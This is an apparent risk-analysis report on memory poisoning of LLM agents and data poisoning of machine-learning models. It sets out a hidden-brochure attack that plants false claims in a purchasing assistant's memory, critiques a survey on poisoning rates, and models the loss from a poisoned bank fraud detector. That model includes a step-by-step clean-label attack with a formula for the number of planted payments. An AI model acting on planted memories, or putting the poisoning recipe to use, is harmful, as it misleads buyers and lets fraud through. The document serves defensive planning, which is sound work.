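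Separating each user's memory also helps, but *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), which introduced the attack that Sunil and colleagues tested, notes that an attacker can get around this by posing as someone else. The paper also found that malicious and legitimate records looked too similar for a simple filter to tell apart.

### A purchasing assistant and a brochure

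Suppose a food manufacturer uses an assistant to read supplier documents, keep notes on them and draw up shortlists. A packaging firm that has never worked with the manufacturer uploads a brochure. One paragraph, in white text on a white background, begins with a question a buyer might ask, "Which supplier should we use for chilled packaging?" It then states that the firm is now the manufacturer's preferred supplier and passed its latest quality audit, although no audit took place. The assistant summarises the brochure and saves the claims in its notes.

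In May, another buyer asks for a shortlist. The assistant retrieves its note, puts the firm first and marks the quality check as complete. The buyer signs a two-year contract for $2.16 million, although a better rival had offered $2 million. The manufacturer overpays by $160,000 and could lose much more if the packaging fails.

The scenario is invented, but researchers have tested a similar attack. In *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a seller hides instructions in a product description so that a recommendation agent promotes the product. Suppliers are also well placed to write a convincing claim. Torres and colleagues group them with employees as insiders because they may know staff names and details of current projects.

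| Point in the story | Control | Why it would stop the claim | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload in March | Keep only text that a human reader can see | The white paragraph disappears | The same claim in ordinary print |
| Saving in March | Let only the official supplier register record audits and approvals | The assistant cannot save "preferred supplier" from a brochure | False claims about other things, such as delivery times |
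| Retrieval in May | Compare each note with the register | The register shows no audit | Claims that the register doesn't cover |
| Shortlist in May | Show the buyer the source of every claim | The only source is the firm's own brochure | A buyer in a hurry |
| Signature in May | Have a second person check the original bids and audit file | The audit file does not exist | An approver who reads only the assistant's summary |

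The rule about saving is the most valuable of these because it depends on who has the authority to make a claim, so it works however the supplier words the claim. The table omits a prompt-injection filter because the paragraph contains no instruction for it to detect.

David Kasabji of the security company Conscia told IT Pro that every memory should carry its source and date, and that unverified memories should come up for review and expire. If notes from suppliers expired after 30 days, the claim from March would be gone by May. He also wants a person to approve contracts and payments, though this gives little protection if the approver sees only the assistant's account of the evidence.

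Companies need to keep their logs for at least as long as their assistants store memories. Microsoft's suggested searches for suspicious links cover at most the past 30 days. If the packaging firm had used a "Summarize with AI" link in March instead of a brochure, running those searches in May would not find the click.

Testing also has to allow for the delay. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher's account of 2,614 simulated attacks, reports that some slow attacks escaped checks that looked at one step at a time. To test for this, the manufacturer could plant a harmless false claim in a brochure and ask the assistant about it a month later.

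Once somebody discovers the false claim, the company has to delete the note and any copies of it, including the May shortlist if the assistant saved it. It then has to review every packaging decision since March. This cleanup is far cheaper than retraining a model, but only if the company can tell which answers relied on the note.

### Common as marketing, rare as sabotage

On one reading of this evidence, memory poisoning is already an everyday commercial nuisance. Microsoft compares it to adware and to the manipulation of search results. Ordinary businesses are doing it with free tools, and each attempt costs almost nothing. Most of the losses would be small and hard to see, such as those from choosing a slightly worse supplier or relying on a biased summary.

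On the other reading, which Kasabji shares, seriously damaging attacks remain mostly demonstrations. *MemPoison* (2026) describes even the research as at an early stage and dependent on simplifying assumptions. When Google searched an archive of the public web for hidden instructions aimed at AI, it found mostly pranks and experiments. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although identical templates on several websites suggested organised tools. However, the instructions Google classed as malicious increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and its search left out the major social media sites.

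Palo Alto Networks says the threat is no longer theoretical, having found hidden instructions on live websites meant to trigger unauthorised payments or destroy data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two further campaigns, including one that disguised a payment scam as software documentation. These cases show criminal intent, but they are prompt injections, which can work as soon as an agent reads the page and don't depend on its memory.

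Known cases of harmful memory poisoning may be scarce because a thief who can make an agent pay today has little reason to plant a false memory and wait six weeks. If companies get better at blocking immediate attacks, delayed ones will become more attractive. The lack of reported losses is also weak evidence of safety, because a company that chose the wrong supplier in May may never connect the decision to a brochure it received in March.

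Planners should therefore write two scenarios. In the first, a supplier's promotional text sways a purchasing decision, which could happen several times a year at a modest cost each time. In the second, an attacker plants new bank details for an existing supplier, which should be much rarer but could lose the company an entire payment. Many finance departments guard against the second by phoning the supplier on a known number before they change its bank details, and they should do the same when the new details come from their own assistant.

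## The survey in which a quarter of firms reported data poisoning

Planners who look up how often companies suffer data poisoning will soon find a survey by IO, a compliance software company formerly called ISMS.online. In September 2025, IO (2025) announced that 26% of the organisations it surveyed in the UK and US had fallen victim to AI data poisoning in the past year. Until then, people had thought such attacks "more theoretical than widespread", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*. Taken literally, the figure makes poisoning more common than ransomware, which only 19% of the same respondents reported.

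### The question and who answered it

The polling firm Censuswide surveyed 3,001 cyber and information security managers, 2,000 in the UK and 1,001 in the US, between 23 July and 7 August 2025. With a random sample of that size, chance would move a result of 26% by less than two points either way, so any larger error must have another cause.

In the survey reported in *The state of information security report 2025*, which Muncaster (2025) wrote for IO, respondents had to pick from a list the kinds of security incident that their business had "experienced" over the previous year. Data breaches came top at 31%, followed by phishing (30%), malware (29%), cloud breaches (27%) and AI data poisoning (26%). The question as printed in the report doesn't define poisoning. IO's press release defines it as hackers corrupting the data that trains AI systems, but nothing indicates that respondents saw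 this definition before they answered.

The report also doesn't show whether the respondents' companies trained any models. The closest figure is the 79% that had adopted "new technologies such as artificial intelligence, machine learning or blockchain" for security, which could include companies that had only bought an email filter. Muncaster links the attacks to systems that companies built in-house on language models, but doesn't say how many companies had one.

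This gap matters because attackers can't poison training data that a company doesn't have. If a share m of the companies had a model that learned from their own data, the poisoning rate among them was 26% divided by m. Attackers would have poisoned the data of just over half of these companies in a single year if m was 50%, and 87% of them if m was 30%.

### How would they know?

To answer the question correctly, a manager has to know that a model misbehaved or that its data contained bad records, and that somebody caused this on purpose. As in the government exercise with the spam filter, ruling out an ordinary fault takes work, and many companies would never try. Yet 86% of IO's respondents felt prepared to detect, defend against and recover from data poisoning, though few companies seem to have the tools to do so. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, only 30% of organisations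 with a breach involving an AI model had robust checks on their training data.

Survey answers can be wrong in both directions. Let p be the true share of companies that attackers poisoned, d the share of those victims that know about it, and f the share of all other companies that report poisoning by mistake. Then

reported share = p × d + (1 − p) × f

If no company reports poisoning by mistake, f is zero. A reported share of 26% then means that attackers poisoned 52% of companies if half of the victims know about it. If only a quarter know, the result is 104%, which is impossible. So IO's figure can't be accurate if victims hardly ever notice poisoning.

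Now suppose the true share is 2% and half of the victims know. For 26% to report poisoning, about a quarter of the unaffected companies must have ticked the box by mistake. Random clicking probably doesn't explain all of those mistakes. Many respondents must have had something in mind.

Respondents may have meant different things by data poisoning. TechInformed quotes IO's own product chief, Sam Peters, as saying that attackers now want to pollute data instead of stealing it, which would also describe vandalism of an ordinary customer database. CSO Online's *Poisoned truth* (2026) notes that even experts use the term for different things, depending on where the manipulation happens. A respondent might have counted a prompt injection, a false document in a knowledge base, or a promotional memory entry like those Microsoft later found. A firm whose spam filter learns from incoming mail could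 argue that attackers try to poison it every day. Respondents were asked what their business had "experienced", which doesn't exclude failed attempts.

### Other answers in the same survey

Some of IO's other results are hard to believe, which makes its data poisoning figure less credible. In 2025, 71% of respondents said their business had been fined for a data breach or a violation of data protection rules within the past year. In the 2024 edition, 0% reported no fine, which would mean every business had been fined. IBM's 2025 report, which covered only organisations that had suffered a breach, found that 32% of breaches led to fines.

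The phishing figures are strange too. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an annual survey by the UK's science department (DSIT) and the Home Office, found that 38% of UK businesses had experienced phishing and 1% ransomware. Most UK businesses are tiny, and the official survey found more breaches and attacks at larger ones. IO polled people with security jobs, who mostly work at companies big enough to need them, so all its figures should be higher than the official ones. Its ransomware figure is 19 times as high, but its phishing figure is lower. In IO's 2024 edition, 12% reported phishing, when the official figure was 42%.

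IO's respondents may have ignored routine phishing and ticked only what felt like a real incident. Careless answers would also pull the percentages for common and rare events towards the same middling figure. Either way, the survey is a poor guide to how threats rank by frequency, so it is weak evidence that poisoning is more common than ransomware.

IO also has an interest in the result, because its software helps companies comply with standards including ISO 42001, which covers AI management. Its chief executive recommends that standard in the press release about poisoning. Censuswide follows the market research industry's code of conduct, and there is no sign that anyone tampered with the answers. A sponsor's interest is more likely to affect which threats go on the list, how loosely the list describes them, and which result becomes the headline. BetaNews covered an earlier edition under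 the headline *Deepfakes are now the second most common security incident*. A year later, the share of firms reporting deepfake incidents had fallen from 33% to 20%, and poisoning was in the headline instead.

IO (2025) later published a separate edition for IT and managed-service companies, 27% of which reported poisoning. These companies are more likely than most to build their own AI systems and to recognise an attack on them, so it is a little surprising that their rate was almost identical to everybody else's. It would be less surprising if the answers reflected a general worry about AI.

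### What breach investigations found

IBM's annual reports are a better source, though IBM has a commercial interest too, because it sells security products. The Ponemon Institute collects the data by interviewing people with first-hand knowledge of a breach, nearly six per organisation in 2025. That year's report covered 600 organisations, 13% of which had a breach involving an AI model or application. Of those, 15% reported data poisoning, which is about 2% of the sample, or roughly 12 organisations. With so few cases, sampling error gives a range of about 1% to 3.5%.

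A further 8% of the organisations did not know whether their breach had involved AI. If all of them had had an AI incident, with poisoning as common as in the known cases, the share affected by poisoning would rise only to about 3%. Of the AI incidents, 26% involved a model that the organisation had trained in-house. So only about 3.4% of the sample had a security incident of any kind involving such a model.

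The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, a period that includes IO's fieldwork. IBM (2026) reported that more than 20% had a breach targeting AI models or applications, and Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the figure as 21%. The summary lists data poisoning among the costliest types but doesn't give its frequency. IBM's two most common causes each accounted for 27% of these AI breaches, so if poisoning was on the same list, it affected at most 27% of the 21%, or just under 6% of the organisations.

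IBM's figures also rank ransomware and poisoning very differently from IO's. In the 2025 edition, 34% of organisations reported ransomware, about 17 times as many as reported poisoning. Both numbers come from the same organisations, so it matters less for this comparison that all of them had suffered a breach.

That restriction does affect the 2% figure. IBM's sample would probably miss a company whose model was trained on false records but that leaked no customer data. But most companies don't have a serious data breach in a given year, so the share of all companies that report poisoning could be well below 2%.

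The official UK survey is a rougher check. Only 3% of businesses had experienced any cyber crime other than phishing. Breaking into a system to corrupt its training data should count as such a crime, although planting false text on a public website might not. The survey's summary has no separate figure for poisoning, and *UK cyber survey criticised over AI threat blindness* (Salivio, 2026) reports that some security specialists doubt how well the government's approach matches AI-driven threats. Only 31% of UK businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, so IO's 26% cannot hold for British business as a whole.

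Publicly documented cases are even scarcer. IO's percentage means that about 780 companies reported data poisoning in its survey alone, whereas NIST's taxonomy describes three real incidents. Victims have good reasons to keep quiet, so the small number of public cases is weak evidence by itself that poisoning is rare. Public incident databases don't show how common it is either, because they can count attempts as losses, as the OECD's did.

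### Fear came before experience

Companies worried about poisoning long before IO's survey. When Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning in 2020, poisoning was their largest concern. Grosse and colleagues, who recount this finding in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), also asked practitioners which attacks they had encountered. Some had encountered poisoning, and some had encountered evasion, in which an attacker disguises an input to fool a finished model. The researchers concluded that security incidents involving machine learning were less common than ordinary ones. They also cite a study of 83 practitioners that found low overall awareness of security, so some of those who reported no attacks may not have known what to look for.

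In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse and colleagues found that attackers would usually lack the access described in research papers. Companies often restricted access to their training data, and the papers assumed that an attacker could alter an impractically large fraction of it.

The 250-document experiment has since shown that the fraction of poisoned data matters less than previously thought, but restricted access is still an obstacle. Unlike a public web page, a bank's table of past transactions is closed to outsiders. They would have to poison it indirectly, by making transactions with the bank that are designed to mislead the model.

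### Hidden or rare?

The argument that companies miss most poisoning starts from their reliance on outsiders to discover other attacks. In IBM's 2025 report, half of the breached organisations learned about the breach from the attacker (19%) or a well-meaning third party (31%). Even with this outside help, organisations took an average of 181 days to identify a breach. Companies are less likely to be alerted to poisoning, because it involves no ransom note and no stolen records for sale. Only 23% of organisations with a breach involving an AI model had tested the model by simulating attacks.

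Some security staff admit to being unsure about attacks that are more visible than data poisoning. ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, polled 681 people in Europe in February 2026, and 35% could not say whether an AI-powered cyberattack had hit their organisation. The question was about attackers who use AI as a weapon, for example to write a convincing phishing email, so the 35% does not directly measure uncertainty about poisoning. But a few hundred altered rows in a training table are much easier to miss than an AI-written email in somebody's inbox.

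But attackers have easier ways to make money than poisoning data. An intruder who reaches a company's database can copy it and demand payment the same week. To profit from poisoning it, the intruder has to work out how the model learns, wait for the next training run, and then exploit the model's mistakes before anybody corrects them. IBM's evidence fits this account. The AI breaches in its 2026 report most often began with compromised connections and plug-ins or with badly configured cloud systems. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes that many stemmed from weaknesses around the model rather than from the model itself. Carlini and colleagues also searched two public datasets for signs that anyone had used their expired-domain trick and found none.

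Profitable poisoning should also show up as losses in a company's accounts. If a corrupted fraud model lets thieves take money every week, the bank sees the losses even if it blames them on something else, and somebody will eventually ask why the model keeps missing the same kind of fraud. Poisoning that nobody ever notices is more plausible where the harm is spread out, as with slightly worse recommendations, and each mistake usually does little harm.

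Costly poisoning of companies' own models is probably rare. The difficulty of detecting poisoning is a reason to set the upper end of the estimate well above what companies report, but it doesn't make IO's 26% more credible, because that figure counts only the cases that respondents believed they had found.

### A range for the risk register

To turn IBM's figures into an annual frequency for a company that trains or fine-tunes its own models, a planner can use

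frequency = (b × q) / (m × d)

Here b is the chance that a company has a serious data breach in a given year, and q is the share of breached companies that report poisoning. Their product is the share of all companies that report poisoning in a year. Dividing by m, the share of companies with a model that an attacker could poison, gives the rate among those companies alone. Dividing by d, the share of poisonings that victims discover, adds the undiscovered ones.

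| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, serious breach in a year | 10% | 20% | 30% | Assumption |
| q, breached companies reporting poisoning | 1% | 2% | 6% | IBM, 2025 and 2026 |
| m, companies with a model to poison | 40% | 40% | 40% | Assumption |
| d, poisonings discovered | 100% | 50% | 20% | Assumption |
| Annual frequency | 0.25% | 2% | 22.5% | Calculated |

The outer columns each combine several extreme guesses that move the estimate in the same direction. A range of 0.5% to 10% a year, with a central estimate of 2%, is easier to defend. That means one poisoning every 200 years at the low end, every 50 years in the middle and every ten years at the high end. The true rate could be higher because the formula leaves out poisoning that didn't involve a data breach, or lower because IBM's respondents may have used the term loosely.

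Each company's place in the range depends mostly on who can influence its training data. A manufacturer whose forecasting model learns from a table that two trusted employees maintain belongs near the bottom, while a payment company whose fraud model retrains every week on strangers' behaviour belongs near the top. A company that only rents a chatbot needs one estimate for its supplier and another for false entries in the chatbot's memory, which are likely to be more frequent and less costly.

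Using IO's 26% instead of 2% would multiply the expected annual loss by 13, which could easily move money away from better-documented threats. A planner can learn more by asking the company's own data team how often it found unexplained records in training data last year, and who decided whether they were deliberate. If the team found none because nobody looked, the planner has no grounds for choosing the low end.

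## A poisoned fraud detector at a bank: estimating the loss

To budget for an event with a frequency of 2% a year, planners also need to estimate its cost. There is hardly any public evidence on what one case of data poisoning costs, so planners usually invent a case and work through it. The case here is a bank whose fraud detector learns from its customers' payments. The bank and its figures are invented, and the estimate is of the loss before any insurance payout.

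This estimate uses Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). The Open Group, a technology standards consortium, describes the method in its *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*. The standard multiplies loss event frequency by loss magnitude, and breaks each factor into parts that are easier to estimate.

In this risk scenario, criminals with ordinary accounts corrupt the fraud detector's training data, and the bank lets fraudulent payments through until it notices. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1* advises analyzing each route of attack separately if the routes differ much in frequency. Farley describes a different route, in which criminals poison a bank's fraud detector through a compromised data provider. The loss is much the same, but this route needs its own frequency estimate because it depends on the provider's security, not on who can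 open an account.

### Two thousand harmless payments

The bank retrains its detector every week on past payments, each marked "fraud" or "harmless". Suppose the detector scores a new payment by the share of similar past payments that were marked fraud, and blocks any payment scoring above 3% until the customer confirms it. Commercial detectors use many more signals, but they often include decision trees, which work roughly like this.

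One pattern is a first payment of about $800, late at night, to a newly added recipient. The training data contains 1,050 such payments, of which 50 were fraud. The detector therefore gives a new payment of this kind a score of 50/1,050, or 4.8%, which is high enough to block it.

The criminals open 100 accounts and send one another 2,000 payments that fit the pattern. The detector blocks the first few hundred, but the account holders confirm them when the bank asks, so the bank releases the money and marks the payments "harmless". After retraining, the detector gives payments of this kind a score of 50/3,050, or 1.6%, and no longer blocks them. The criminals can now use the pattern to empty accounts they have taken over from real customers, who would have refused to confirm the payments.

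The number of planted payments the criminals need is

n > f/τ − N

where f is the number of past frauds in the pattern, N the number of past payments in it, and τ the threshold. Here n is 617, so 2,000 leaves a wide margin. All the planted records are true, so this is clean-label poisoning, and if the bank trains on 10 million payments, the poison rate is only 0.02%. The attack costs the criminals little, because the money only moves between their own accounts.

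Routine retraining can also undo the attack. At $800 per payment, $40,000 of missed fraud a day is 50 payments. Once the bank has marked 43 of them as fraud, the score is back above 3%. A single day's losses would therefore repair the detector at the next retraining, provided that customers complain and the bank records their complaints in the training data. The attack lasts longer if complaints wait in a queue for weeks, if another department records the losses as disputes, or if the criminals keep planting harmless payments. The criminals would need to plant about 32 harmless payments for every confirmed fraud, or about 1,600 a day, which somebody should notice. A planner at a real bank should therefore ask early how many days pass between a customer's complaint and a corrected record in the training table.

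### What one event costs

FAIR sorts losses into six forms: productivity, response, replacement, fines and judgments, competitive advantage, and reputation. The list mainly helps planners check that they haven't forgotten a cost. The attack on the bank directly causes four costs.

| Cost | Amount | Form of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fraud, which the bank refunds | $40,000 a day | Replacement |
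| Investigation | $0.5 million | Response |
| Retraining and testing the detector | $0.4 million | Replacement |
| 30 days of manual review | $1.5 million | Productivity |

The last three add up to $2.4 million however long the attack lasts. Losses from missed fraud grow every day, so the total depends on when the bank discovers the attack.

| Detected after | Chance | Missed fraud | Fixed costs | Total loss |
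|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 30% | $0.4 million | $2.4 million | $2.8 million |
| 60 days | 50% | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | $4.8 million |
| 180 days | 20% | $7.2 million | $2.4 million | $9.6 million |

Weighting each total by its chance gives a mean of $5.16 million. The slowest fifth of cases contributes 37% of that mean.

The chances in the table depend heavily on the bank's size. If ordinary fraud costs it $100,000 a day, an extra $40,000 should stand out within a week or two. If ordinary fraud costs $2 million a day, the same $40,000 adds only 2% and could stay hidden for months. A small bank should therefore put more weight on the 10-day case.

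Full manual review costs $50,000 a day, more than the fraud it is meant to stop. By the rule used earlier for the email filter, the bank should therefore leave the detector running even if it is certain about the poisoning. Full review makes sense only if the bank fears that the criminals have poisoned other patterns too, or that they will steal faster once they realise the bank has noticed. If staff could review only the cases that match the affected pattern, at perhaps $5,000 a day, the bank would save $1.35 million per event.

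Published figures for retraining are much higher than $0.4 million, but they concern larger models. Lebo's *What's New about Generative AI Risk?* puts the cost of retraining an image generator at $1 million to $10 million. That range would raise the bank's mean loss to between $5.8 million and $14.8 million. In Lebo's example of "data poisoning", however, copyrighted images enter the training data without an attacker, which NIST would not count as poisoning. Farley gives a wider range, from thousands of dollars to millions. A bank can get a better number by asking its own data team what the last full retraining cost.

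The estimate so far leaves out what FAIR calls secondary losses, which arise when customers, regulators or others react to the event. An analyst estimates the chance that they react and the cost if they do. A 20% chance of $5 million in fines and settlements would add $1 million to the mean loss. The bank's planners may reasonably leave these losses out of a first estimate like this one, as long as they record the omission.

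FAIR's analysis standard requires a loss event to be observable, and treats a loss that nobody has observed yet as only a threat event. This suits ransomware, which victims notice at once, but it fits poisoning awkwardly. The bank could lose $7.2 million over 180 days before any of it counted as a loss event. The sensible fix is to date the event from the first missed fraud, though the bank will learn that date only afterwards, if at all.

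### From attempts to a yearly figure

FAIR splits loss event frequency into two factors. Threat event frequency is how often somebody tries, and vulnerability is the chance that an attempt causes a loss. The bank's planners assume one attempt every five years and a success rate of 25%:

0.2 attempts a year × 25% = 0.05 loss events a year

0.05 × $5.16 million = $258,000 a year

Planners can split each factor again. The frequency of attempts is the frequency of contact between attacker and target, multiplied by the probability that the attacker acts. Criminals can make payments through the bank every day, so contact is no obstacle. Whether they act depends on what they expect to gain, how much effort the attack takes, and how likely they are to get caught. The potential gain is large, but criminals have quicker ways to steal, and 100 accounts that have passed identity checks leave a lot of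 evidence for investigators.

Vulnerability is the probability that the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defence, both expressed as percentiles of the attacker population. Few banks would know which percentile of fraudsters their training data could resist, but The Open Group also allows analysts to estimate vulnerability directly, as the share of attempts that succeed. The bank could approximate this share by planting payments in a copy of its training data, retraining a copy of the detector, and counting how often the score falls below the threshold. This test would not show whether real criminals could open the accounts, but vulnerability is still the easiest frequency input to improve with an experiment.

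The yearly figure is an average that will not match any actual year. In about 95 years out of 100 the bank loses nothing to this scenario, and in the others it loses at least $2.8 million. Over five years, the chance of at least one event is

1 − e^(−0.05 × 5) = 22%

An event that lasts 180 days has a 1% chance of happening in any one year (0.05 × 20%), so $9.6 million is roughly a 1-in-100-year loss. The bank should use this figure to decide how much capital to hold. The $258,000 is more useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention each year.

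All these results scale with the frequency, which is the weakest input.

| Loss events a year | Where the number comes from | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Low end of the range based on breach investigations | $26,000 |
| 0.02 | Central estimate of that range | $103,000 |
| 0.05 | The bank's planners | $258,000 |
| 0.26 | IO's survey, misapplied | $1.34 million |

IO's 26% covers whatever its respondents understood by data poisoning, but the bank needs the rate at which one specific attack succeeds against one model and costs millions. Even if 26% were an accurate rate of attempts against this detector, three-quarters would fail, leaving 0.065 loss events and an expected loss of $335,000 a year. The planners' own 0.05 is probably too high as well, because the range based on breach investigations was meant to cover every kind of poisoning of a company's own models.

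FAIR calls a risk "unstable" if losses are rare only because attacks are rare, with no preventive control in place. The bank's risk doesn't quite fit that definition because some attempts would fail, but one in four would succeed, which is poor protection. If a criminal group published instructions for a working attack and attempts rose to two a year, the expected loss would rise tenfold, to $2.58 million, without any change at the bank. The label belongs next to the dollar figure in the risk register because someone who saw only the figure could mistake a weak defence for an adequate one.

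### What FAIR-AIR adds

FAIR-AIR adapts FAIR to AI risks without changing its arithmetic. The FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*, which Lebo wrote, sets out five steps: identify how the company is exposed to generative AI, write scenarios, quantify them with FAIR, find what drives each risk, and compare ways to treat it. The first step is the main addition, and it lists five sources of exposure: staff using AI tools without approval, building a large language model, hosting one, renting a managed one, and attackers who use AI. A company that went through the list would probably find scenarios it had missed.

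The playbook also gives an example of a finished statement, a 5% chance that employees will leak sensitive information through a language model in the next year, at a cost of $5 million. The expected loss is $250,000 a year, almost the same as the bank's figure. A manager can compare the two at a glance, which would be impossible if one risk were rated "high" and the other "likely".

FAIR-AIR fits the bank's case only loosely, because the detector scores payments and doesn't generate anything. The closest of the five sources is the active attack, though the criminals here need no AI of their own. FAIR-AIR is more relevant if the bank rents its detector. The FAIR Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier* covers AI from outside suppliers, and its list of costs includes manual work and lost revenue while the system is down, as well as the engineering effort of removing a compromised model and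 fitting a new one. That engineering cost would replace the $0.4 million for retraining, and could easily be larger.

The same guide sorts suppliers into three tiers. For the top tier, which includes providers of large language models, it recommends simulated attacks and real-time monitoring. For the second, which includes AI built into business software such as financial forecasting tools, it recommends checks on privacy, bias and human oversight. A rented fraud detector could easily end up in the second tier because of the kind of software it is, and then nobody would test it for poisoning. The bank would do better to assign tiers by the cost of failure, and an expected loss of several million dollars per event is a good reason to put the detector in the top tier.

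### Faster detection or fewer successful attempts

The estimate becomes useful when the bank has to choose between controls. The whole calculation fits in one line:

yearly loss = a × s × (C + m × t)

Here a is the number of attempts a year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, C is the fixed cost of an event, m is the daily loss from missed fraud, and t is the mean number of days before detection (69 in this case). A control is worth buying if it lowers one of these numbers enough to save more than it costs.

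To detect the poisoning sooner, the bank could keep a second detector trained only on payments more than a year old and compare its scores with the live detector's every week. The old detector would still score the poisoned pattern at 4.8%, while the live one would score it at 1.6%, and an analyst would investigate the gap. If this raised the chance of detection within 10 days to 70%, and lowered the chances of the 60-day and 180-day cases to 25% and 5%, the mean time to detection would fall to 31 days and the mean loss to $3.64 million.

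The bank could instead make attempts fail more often by limiting how many payments from recently opened accounts may enter the training data for any one pattern. With a limit of 600, the score would fall only to 50/1,650, or 3.03%, and the detector would keep blocking the pattern. Patient criminals could still get around the limit by letting their accounts age first, so suppose the success rate falls from 25% to 10% rather than to zero.

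| | No new control | Faster detection | Limit on new accounts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss events a year | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mean loss per event | $5.16 million | $3.64 million | $5.16 million | $3.64 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $258,000 | $182,000 | $103,000 | $73,000 |
| Chance of a $9.6 million loss in a year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 1,000 |

The limit saves about $155,000 a year and faster detection about $76,000. The gap is partly because even instant detection would leave the $2.4 million of fixed costs, so it could save at most 53% of the expected loss, while prevention could in principle save all of it. Faster detection does more to reduce the risk of a rare, very large loss, because it makes the 180-day case much less likely. A bank that could survive several small losses but not one of $9.6 million might sensibly choose faster detection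 despite its lower average saving.

The averages also undervalue detection because they cover only one scenario. The limit on new accounts doesn't stop an employee who edits the table or a compromised data provider. Comparing two detectors could reveal either, and could also catch an honest mistake in the data. Detection might come out ahead if the savings were added up across all these scenarios. However, it also raises false alarms, because customers' habits change over a year. The limit keeps honest payments by new customers out of the training data, so the detector may block those customers too often.

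FAIR has no separate category for detection because detection can help at several points, as it could at the bank. If the analyst notices the gap in scores while the criminals are still planting payments, the bank loses nothing and the control has worked as prevention. If criminals hear that the bank compares detectors, some may not try, which would be deterrence under FAIR. The table includes neither effect.

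If each control costs $100,000 a year, the limit on new accounts pays for itself when the frequency is above about 3.2% a year, and faster detection when it is above 6.6%. The planners only need to judge whether the frequency is above or below these thresholds. At the 2% central estimate, neither control is worth $100,000 a year for this scenario alone.

### Beside a ransomware attack

To compare the scenario with ransomware, the bank also needs a frequency and a cost for ransomware. Insurance claims give a rough frequency. *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 0.32% of the insurer Coalition's policyholders made ransomware claims in 2025. Most of those policyholders are smaller businesses than a bank. Coalition (2026) also found that companies with over $100 million in revenue made cyber claims of all kinds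 five times as often as smaller ones, which would suggest about 1.6% a year for ransomware. A second insurer, Chubb, received about 10 cyber claims per 100 policies from its large clients (Insurance Journal, 2026). If ransomware made up 21% of those claims, as it did at Coalition, the rate would be 2.1%. A figure of 2% is consistent with both estimates.

Estimates of the cost vary more. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), from another insurer, gives an average ransomware claim of $731,000 in finance and insurance, against $508,000 overall. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in Financial Services 2025* (2025) surveyed victims and found an average recovery cost of $1.74 million. Claims tend to understate the full loss because policies have limits. At-Bay's largest business interruption claim stopped at the client's $5 million limit, and the insurer thinks the real cost was much higher.

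| Scenario at the bank | Events a year | Mean loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, At-Bay's cost | 2% | $0.73 million | $15,000 |
| Ransomware, Sophos' cost | 2% | $1.74 million | $35,000 |
| Poisoning, low frequency | 0.5% | $5.16 million | $26,000 |
| Poisoning, planners' frequency | 5% | $5.16 million | $258,000 |

By the planners' figures, poisoning costs over seven times as much as ransomware. Using the higher ransomware cost, the two scenarios would cost the same if poisoning had a 0.67% chance of happening each year, or about once in 150 years. That frequency is within the plausible range, so poisoning may not be the more expensive risk.

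The bank has another reason not to move money from ransomware to poisoning based on this table. The 2% ransomware rate comes from companies that already pay for backups, monitoring and staff training, while the bank's poisoning figure assumes almost no protection. Cutting the ransomware budget would raise the 2%, so the bank should compare how much an extra dollar would save in each scenario, which the table's totals don't show.

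Part of the difference in cost comes from time. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports that 55% of victims recovered within a week and 83% within a month. At the bank, there is a 70% chance that the poisoning runs for at least 60 days before recovery begins. Time also matters in ransomware attacks, where At-Bay found that the third of victims whose business was interrupted had claims three times as high. Planners should therefore focus most on downtime when estimating ransomware losses and on time to detection when estimating poisoning losses.

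Mixing types of source can reverse the comparison. In the 2026 Sophos survey, 2,158 organisations reported a ransomware attack, apparently out of 5,000 asked, or 43%. An earlier edition, Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in Financial Services 2024* (2024), put the share at 65% for financial firms. Multiplying the 2026 survey's rate by its mean recovery cost of $1.70 million gives $734,000 a year, nearly three times the poisoning figure. The 2026 rate is more than 130 times Coalition's claim rate, partly because the survey covers larger organisations and includes attacks that victims stopped (41% of them before any encryption). Companies may also never claim for small losses. Ransomware surveys therefore have the same weakness as IO's poisoning survey. If a planner takes the frequency of one threat from a survey and the other from claims, the comparison will mostly reflect the difference between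 the sources.

### What a simulation adds

The bank's calculation uses three detection times and a single value for everything else. In practice, an analyst would give each input a range. The Open Group recommends making the range wide enough that the analyst is 90% confident it contains the true value. Its test is to imagine choosing between two bets that each pay $1,000. One wins if the true value falls inside the range, and the other is a spin of a wheel with a 90% chance of winning. If the analyst prefers the wheel, the range is too narrow.

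With ranges, multiplying by hand no longer gives the whole answer, and FAIR analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. For the bank, it would work as follows:

1. The program picks an attempt rate and a success rate at random from their ranges, and draws the number of successful attacks in one imaginary year. This is usually zero.
2. For each attack, it draws a detection time, a daily loss and the fixed costs, and calculates the total.
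3. It records the year's loss and starts again, for thousands of years.
4. It sorts the results, so that the analyst can read off how often the loss exceeded any given amount.

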